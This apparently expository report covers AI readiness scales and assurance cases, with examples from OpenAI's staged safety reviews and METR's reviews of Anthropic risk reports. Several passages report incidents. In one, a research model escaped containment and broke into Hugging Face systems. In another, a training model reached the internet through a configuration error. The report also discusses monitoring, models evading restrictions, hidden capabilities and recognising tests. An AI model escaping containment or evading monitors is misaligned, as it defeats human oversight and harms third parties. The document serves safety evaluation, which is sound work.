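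Most of the gap between 6.2 and 4.5 comes from the change of scale. When a single assessor switched from the AI-adapted scale to the new one, the average fell by 1.5. Using the panel lowered it by another 0.2, because two theses dropped from 5 to 4. In one of them, on tomato detection, a panel assessor that looked only at data quality found a sentence the single assessor had missed, admitting that the validation data were unbalanced. This is an advantage of dividing the work, though the panel took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for the single assessor.

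These scores don't show which scale is right, because no experts had scored the theses. Vasquez and colleagues argue that the AI-adapted results are too high because student projects usually end well short of deployment. This is plausible, but the same argument would equally support giving every thesis a 4 regardless of its content.

At least one of the high scores looks wrong. The model gave level 7 to a 2009 thesis whose algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera, even though its output included the caveat that one object was not enough to establish wider use. But the error may come from how the model applied the AI-adapted scale, and a human expert using the same definitions might have assigned a 4. Expert scores for the same theses under each scale would help show whether the scale is badly designed or the model misapplied it.

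### More scales and a shared abbreviation

Other proposals address smaller or broader targets. In *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)*, Guinard (2026) scores prompts, the written instructions that control a language model, because companies now depend on them as they do on other software. A prompt needs a high enough overall score and a minimum score in each of five areas, including reliability and security, so good results in one area can't offset a serious weakness in another. Carchidi recommends that the US government convene a working group to decide whether civilian AI agents need Autonomy Readiness Levels, and points to two related projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

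The number of scales undermines one of the main arguments for them. Lavin and colleagues want their levels to be a common language for people in different teams and organizations, as the original levels were for NASA. But Vasquez and colleagues also describe a third scale abbreviated AIRL, for companies adopting AI, along with an eleven-level scale for AI projects and a nine-level scale for clinical AI. A supplier who advertises "AIRL 6" could be reporting tests in a larger workflow or a company's readiness to adopt AI.

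### Do the levels expire?

GAO's experts said an ordinary readiness rating stays valid for a few months at most, but the AI scales mostly tie reassessment to events rather than dates.

Lavin and colleagues have the strictest rule, which returns a deployed system to level 7 whenever it is changed. This is sensible after a major update, but it would keep a frequently updated product such as ChatGPT at level 7 almost permanently. Because the rule treats every change alike, users could tell from the level that the evidence was out of date, but not whether the change was a corrected typing error or a new model.

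An unchanged system can also become less safe if its users or surroundings change. Browne and Bailey warn that an AI system can become "un-ready" in this way after deployment. They want monitoring to trigger a new assessment when the system fails in a new way, which works only if people notice the failure.

Vasquez and colleagues reserve level 9 for systems with monitoring and a process for retraining or feedback, and they score a reworked system on its current state. But their software scores a system from a document, which doesn't change when the system does. In 2026 it gave the 2009 thesis a 5. That score reflects what the student had shown at the time, not whether the method would work with today's cameras. Guinard's scale attaches each score to a numbered version of the prompt, including the model that runs it, so users can at least see when a score belongs to an older version. He leaves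 open how to handle models that keep evolving.

### Do raters agree?

There is little evidence on whether two assessors would give the same AI system the same level. Vasquez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betancourt and colleagues, who trained a language-model assistant to assign ordinary readiness levels. On eight real prototypes, the assistant matched the experts' level four times and was one level off three times. An error of one level matters a good deal if it moves a system from 6 to 7, and eight prototypes are too few to establish how often such errors happen.

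In the ten-thesis test, the single assessor and the panel never differed by more than one level on the new scale. But both used the same language model and the same rules, so they could make the same mistakes. Vasquez and colleagues plan a larger study with expert scores, which would also measure how well the experts agree.

Assessors are likely to disagree on some of the criteria. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that alignment is partly a value judgment and that human readiness can be subjective. Lavin and colleagues rely on review panels, whose members can settle their differences through discussion, but agreement within one panel doesn't show that another would reach the same decision.

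The definitions may contain mistakes that only use would reveal. In the scale by Hobbs and colleagues, the software requirement for level 7 repeats the one for level 3 word for word and calls for "early prototypes" of the code, even though level 6 already requires code that meets every standard for flight. This is presumably a copying error, but an assessor who followed the text could pass software at level 7 that would fail at level 6. Hobbs and colleagues describe their levels as a starting point and ask readers to report how well the levels work in practice.

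### Do higher scores mean less harm?

Vasquez and colleagues base their scale mainly on the test environment, partly because they believe it is related to the risk that remains after testing. The belief is reasonable, since a trial in real use can reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss. But the study of ten theses can't confirm it, because it compared scores only with other scores. The military systems and the docking spacecraft were hypothetical, so they have no record of harm to check the belief against either.

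A proper test of whether readiness scores predict harm would need many AI systems scored before release and followed in use. Assessors would have to assign the scores without knowing the outcomes, unlike the managers in GAO's 1999 study, who rated their technologies afterward. Researchers would also need to know how often each system was used, because a popular system could have more incidents without being more dangerous. Even then, organizations might supervise low-scoring systems more closely, which could reduce the harm they caused and make the scores look less predictive.

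The scales could still be worth using before anyone runs such a test. A developer who has to find real data for level 4, or train operators to meet a human-readiness requirement, may discover a fault while doing that work. A checklist without levels could prompt the same work, however. The case for the number itself is weaker, because a manager may assume that a system with a 7 is safer than one with a 6, which nobody in these studies has tested.

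### Grading the evidence itself

Most requirements in these scales concern the system or the organization around it. For a safety claim, it would also help to grade the evidence, so that a thorough test by independent evaluators counts for more than a brief one by the developer.

The assurance strand in the scale by Hobbs and colleagues comes closest. It starts with some consideration of risks at level 1, and safety concerns are identified at level 2. By level 6, tests must include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. Level 8 requires the system to pass every formal test needed to qualify it for space, including stress tests, and level 9 requires success in several programs.

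This strand grades the kind of test more than the strength of its result. At level 4, a "relatively small" number of scenarios is enough if it can characterize the system's reliability and safety. Twenty scenarios without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Under this definition, one assessor could accept twenty scenarios and another could insist on two thousand. The strand also doesn't distinguish between tests run by the developer and those run by someone else.

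Guinard requires a package of evidence for each level, including test results and a record of the version tested. An outsider could judge the strength of the evidence from the package, but not from the level alone. Browne and Bailey suggest that the Pentagon could also require a report called an "AI safety case" before deploying any system with an AI component. A decision maker could then examine the argument for the system's safety and the supporting evidence, as well as a score.

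## Assurance cases and the conditions attached to evidence

An assurance case is a written argument that links a safety claim to evidence and includes the context in which the argument holds. AI companies usually call it a safety case. It records which version of a system the assessors examined, who operated it and what the system had permission to do, none of which a buyer can learn from a readiness score of 7. A developer who uses prototype tests in an assurance case has to write down and support premise 2, the assumption that the tests resemble real use.

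AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind. Outside reviewers who examined one of Anthropic's in October 2026 tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, a reason that will stop applying as the models improve.

### Claim, context, evidence and defeater

A claim is a statement about the system that could be false, such as a limit on how often it causes a certain harm. The context is the conditions that the claim covers. Evidence is a test result, analysis or operating record that supports the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even if all the evidence is accurate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy in which a top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence.

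Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a language model to answer its pharmacists' questions about doses. A very short assurance case might look like this.

| Part | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most one use in 1,000 leads to a patient receiving a dangerous dose |
| Context | Version 3.1 of the model, trained pharmacists at one hospital, permission to read records but not change them |
| Evidence A | Version 3.1 gave dangerous advice on 12 of 6,000 questions drawn at random from the pharmacy's records (0.2%) |
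| Evidence B | Pharmacists caught 270 of 300 dangerous answers that researchers had mixed into their normal work (90%) |
| Evidence C | Engineers confirmed that the records system rejects any change the model tries to make |
| Defeater | Pharmacists may check less carefully once they have come to trust the model |

The pharmacists miss one dangerous answer in ten, so about 0.02% of uses, or one in 5,000, would lead to a dangerous dose. This leaves some margin for sampling error. Evidence C matters because the calculation assumes that a pharmacist sees every answer before it affects a patient. The defeater concerns evidence B, which came from a short trial. The hospital could repeat the trial every few months, or list the problem as unresolved and let the person approving the system decide whether to accept it.

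### Changing the model, the users and the tools

The context shows which evidence a change affects. Each column below makes one change to the original case.

| Evidence | New model version | Patients replace pharmacists | Model may change prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rate of dangerous advice | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| B. Share of errors that people catch | Replace | Replace | Replace |
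| C. Block on changing records | Keep | Keep | Replace |

A new version needs its error rate measured again. It also needs a new trial with pharmacists, because the errors planted in the earlier trial resembled the old version's. Suppose that version 3.2 makes half as many dangerous errors but explains them so persuasively that pharmacists catch only 40%. Dangerous doses would then result from 0.06% of uses, three times the previous rate. The hospital can keep evidence C because the records system enforces the block, whichever model is running, but it may need to review that evidence if the new model is much better at finding security flaws.

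If the hospital gives the unchanged model to patients, they will ask different questions and leave out details, as participants in the Oxford trial did. They will also catch fewer mistakes. If patients caught only 20% of them, one use in 625 would lead to a dangerous dose even if the model's error rate stayed the same, and the claim would be false.

If the model can change prescriptions itself, no pharmacist checks the changes. At the old error rate, one use in 500 would then cause a dangerous dose. But that rate is the wrong measure because it came from a test of advice, and a model that gives good advice could still change the wrong patient's record.

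The original results still hold for version 3.1 in its original setting, so the hospital can keep them and use them again if, for example, it withdraws the new version.

### Why testing alone can't support very high confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why an assurance case for a very dangerous system needs more than test results. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without one is only about 50%. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies. Aviation therefore has a harder version of the testing problem that Kalra and Paddock quantified for cars.

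Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers also examine the design and construction, which gives them reason to believe the critical systems have few or no faults. Tests add to this confidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who are 95% confident that a system has no faults and then see it run for *n* hours without failing can expect another 10*n* hours without a failure.

A little arithmetic shows where this confidence comes from. Let *c* be the engineers' confidence that the system has no faults, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would get through the first *n* hours anyway. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, then

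chance of no failure in the next 10*n* hours = (*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*¹¹) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*)

With *c* = 0.95, this is at least 96% for any *x*. With *c* = 0.1, it could be as low as 16%. The test is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from what the engineers already knew about the design.

Developers can also build up evidence in stages. For a small fleet's first year, they might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation, which 10,000 hours of testing could support. Experience from that year would then support confidence in a larger fleet the next year. Philip Koopman has criticized this approach when it relies on tests and operating experience alone, but accepts it when engineers have good prior grounds for confidence. The method works only if the future resembles the past, so a software update can undermine it.

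Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't currently get such grounds for confidence from machine learning. Developers train a model on examples and can't inspect its workings well enough to rule out faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend relying on the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, or "guards", that check what it does. In the pharmacy, an ordinary program could reject any dose above a fixed limit. The evidence for that program would still apply if the model changed, which would make the case easier to maintain.

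But a guard needs a clear definition of what to reject, such as a dose limit. No simple rule can recognize a misleading summary of an intelligence report. In a self-driving car, a guard that prevents collisions must first detect other vehicles, and it may need machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems also need evidence about the AI components.

### Carrying safety claims through development

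The pharmacy's case has three pieces of evidence, so someone can update it by hand. A company that changes its models every week would struggle to do the same for a case that relies on hundreds of tests. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes attaching machine-readable safety claims to each dataset, model and tool as it passes through development.

Each claim contains a property, a way to measure it, the measured value, a description, the evidence and the context. In one example, the claim records that an image classifier scored 0.85 on a test of resistance to deliberate attacks, using a particular dataset and software version. It also includes a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code calculated from the model's contents. If anyone alters the model, the code no longer matches, so the company can't accidentally use the old result for the new version.

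Zhao also sets rules for what happens to a claim when developers use one component to make another. For instance, developers can't copy the claim that a dataset contains no personal information to a model trained on it. Zhao would replace that yes-or-no claim with a measurement of how well the model resists attempts to find out what it memorized. An automated check then blocks the release if a required claim is missing or its value is too low. Zhao demonstrated a prototype on a system that retrieves documents to help a language model answer questions.

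The hash reliably identifies a changed model, but the rules for combining claims are less dependable. Zhao suggests that when two models vote on an answer, the pair could conservatively be given the lower of their scores, such as 0.6 for models that scored 0.8 and 0.6. But if both models must be right, and they fail on different inputs, the pair could succeed only 40% of the time. As with readiness scores, the developers would still have to test the two models together. The hash also stays the same when a new group starts using the model, so somebody has to record who the users are and notice when they change.

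### OpenAI's reviews from research to release

OpenAI set out its first guidelines for safety cases in September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and feedback. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

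OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, staff use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

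| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated computing environment | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters for dangerous uses, monitoring |
| Public release | Many more users and tasks, including people trying to cause harm | Alignment, filters, investigation of misuse afterward |

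The reviews are necessary because the main safety argument changes between stages. During research, OpenAI relies on containment, since it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Staff use removes much of that containment, so a model's record of staying inside an isolated environment provides little evidence of how it will behave when it can edit the company's code. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and has it repeat recorded coding tasks, a form of deployment simulation. Before release, it adds automated attacks and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders. It also reviews the alerts from staff use, which is the nearest thing to a trial in the operational environment, but employees are a poor sample of the public because few are trying to misuse the model.

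OpenAI strengthened these requirements after a research model escaped its containment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had never planned to release that model, so a review held only before release would have come too late or not at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on compliance with California and European Union rules, covers models in public use but only some of the risks from internal use.

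A defeater can appear after a company has improved its safeguards. In another incident, on September 20, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. It now stops a job automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, since most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate.

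### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic numbers its claims, which makes its arguments easier to examine. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

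One supporting claim relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, so it needs premise 2, that the new models resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Anthropic lists reasons for doubt, which would be defeaters in an assurance case. Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and the models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that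 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers agreed with the conclusion, but if a new model were more capable, they would have to rely on the parts of the argument they had found weak. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

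### Why an argument from limited capability lapses

For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to be able to do so and the safeguards have to fail:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(able to cause the harm) × P(safeguards fail)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause the harm, and safeguards that would fail half the time. The risk is 0.05%. If the next model has a 90% chance of being able to cause the harm, the risk rises to 4.5%, although its alignment and safeguards are no worse. To bring the risk back down, the developer would have to make the product of the other two probabilities 90 times smaller.

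Limited capability is a good argument for safety while it holds true, because nobody has to know what the model is trying to do. But the evidence for limited capability weakens before the claim becomes false. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR couldn't establish a limit from these tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of evidence from Anthropic and the general trend in capabilities. Once a model passes most of the available tests, such a judgment depends more on the trend and less on measured failures.

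By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but that they could plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

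OpenAI has had to replace such an argument for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked this ability, and its rules required stronger safeguards. The threshold worked as an expiry condition for the argument, although it depended on OpenAI's tests detecting the ability in time.

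### Bias, cost and decisions already made

A team that has to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. An assurance case can make this worse, because a well-organized argument may look convincing even if no one searched seriously for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby propose having people challenge the argument as well as support it. METR did this for Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

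The work involved is a fair objection to requiring a full case for every model. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and a document that long can't accompany every minor update. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that systems normally need assurance only if their harms must be rare. Evidence that still holds after an update also saves work, as the block on changing prescriptions did in the pharmacy. But it saves the least work when a company replaces the model itself, because most evidence about behavior then has to be replaced too.

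It is harder to answer the objection that companies write these arguments to justify decisions they have already made. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic had released the model. The review came too late to inform the release, though it could still improve the argument, and Anthropic supplied a revised version. OpenAI's reviews come before each change of stage, so they can affect the decision. OpenAI has held back at least one model on safety grounds, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). This decision shows that the company hadn't settled every outcome in advance, but not how strict its reviews usually are.

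### Independent review and expiry conditions

Outside reviewers have less reason to defend a release, but they depend on the company for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. These ties are a good reason to use more than one reviewer. They haven't stopped METR from publishing criticism, but being able to publish criticism doesn't give a reviewer the power to stop a release.

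Even when an outside assessor has extensive access, the public may be unable to check the result. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. OpenAI has since started a pilot with four outside groups, including METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, resolving disputes and publishing results.

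Expiry conditions help with a different problem, which is that people may keep using an argument after its context has changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models the company had deployed that summer. According to METR (2025), Anthropic applied this assessment to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and to future models only within a specified scope. A hospital could limit the safety case for its pharmacy model in the same way. The case would expire if the model version changed, if anyone other than a pharmacist got access, if the model gained permission to change records, or if six months passed without a new test of how many errors the pharmacists caught.

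Such conditions work only if somebody checks them. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An expiry condition tied to those filters would have applied from the first day of the gap, but nobody would have known to act on it. To catch such a failure sooner, a company would have to test its safeguards regularly while they are in use, for example by sending them requests they should block.
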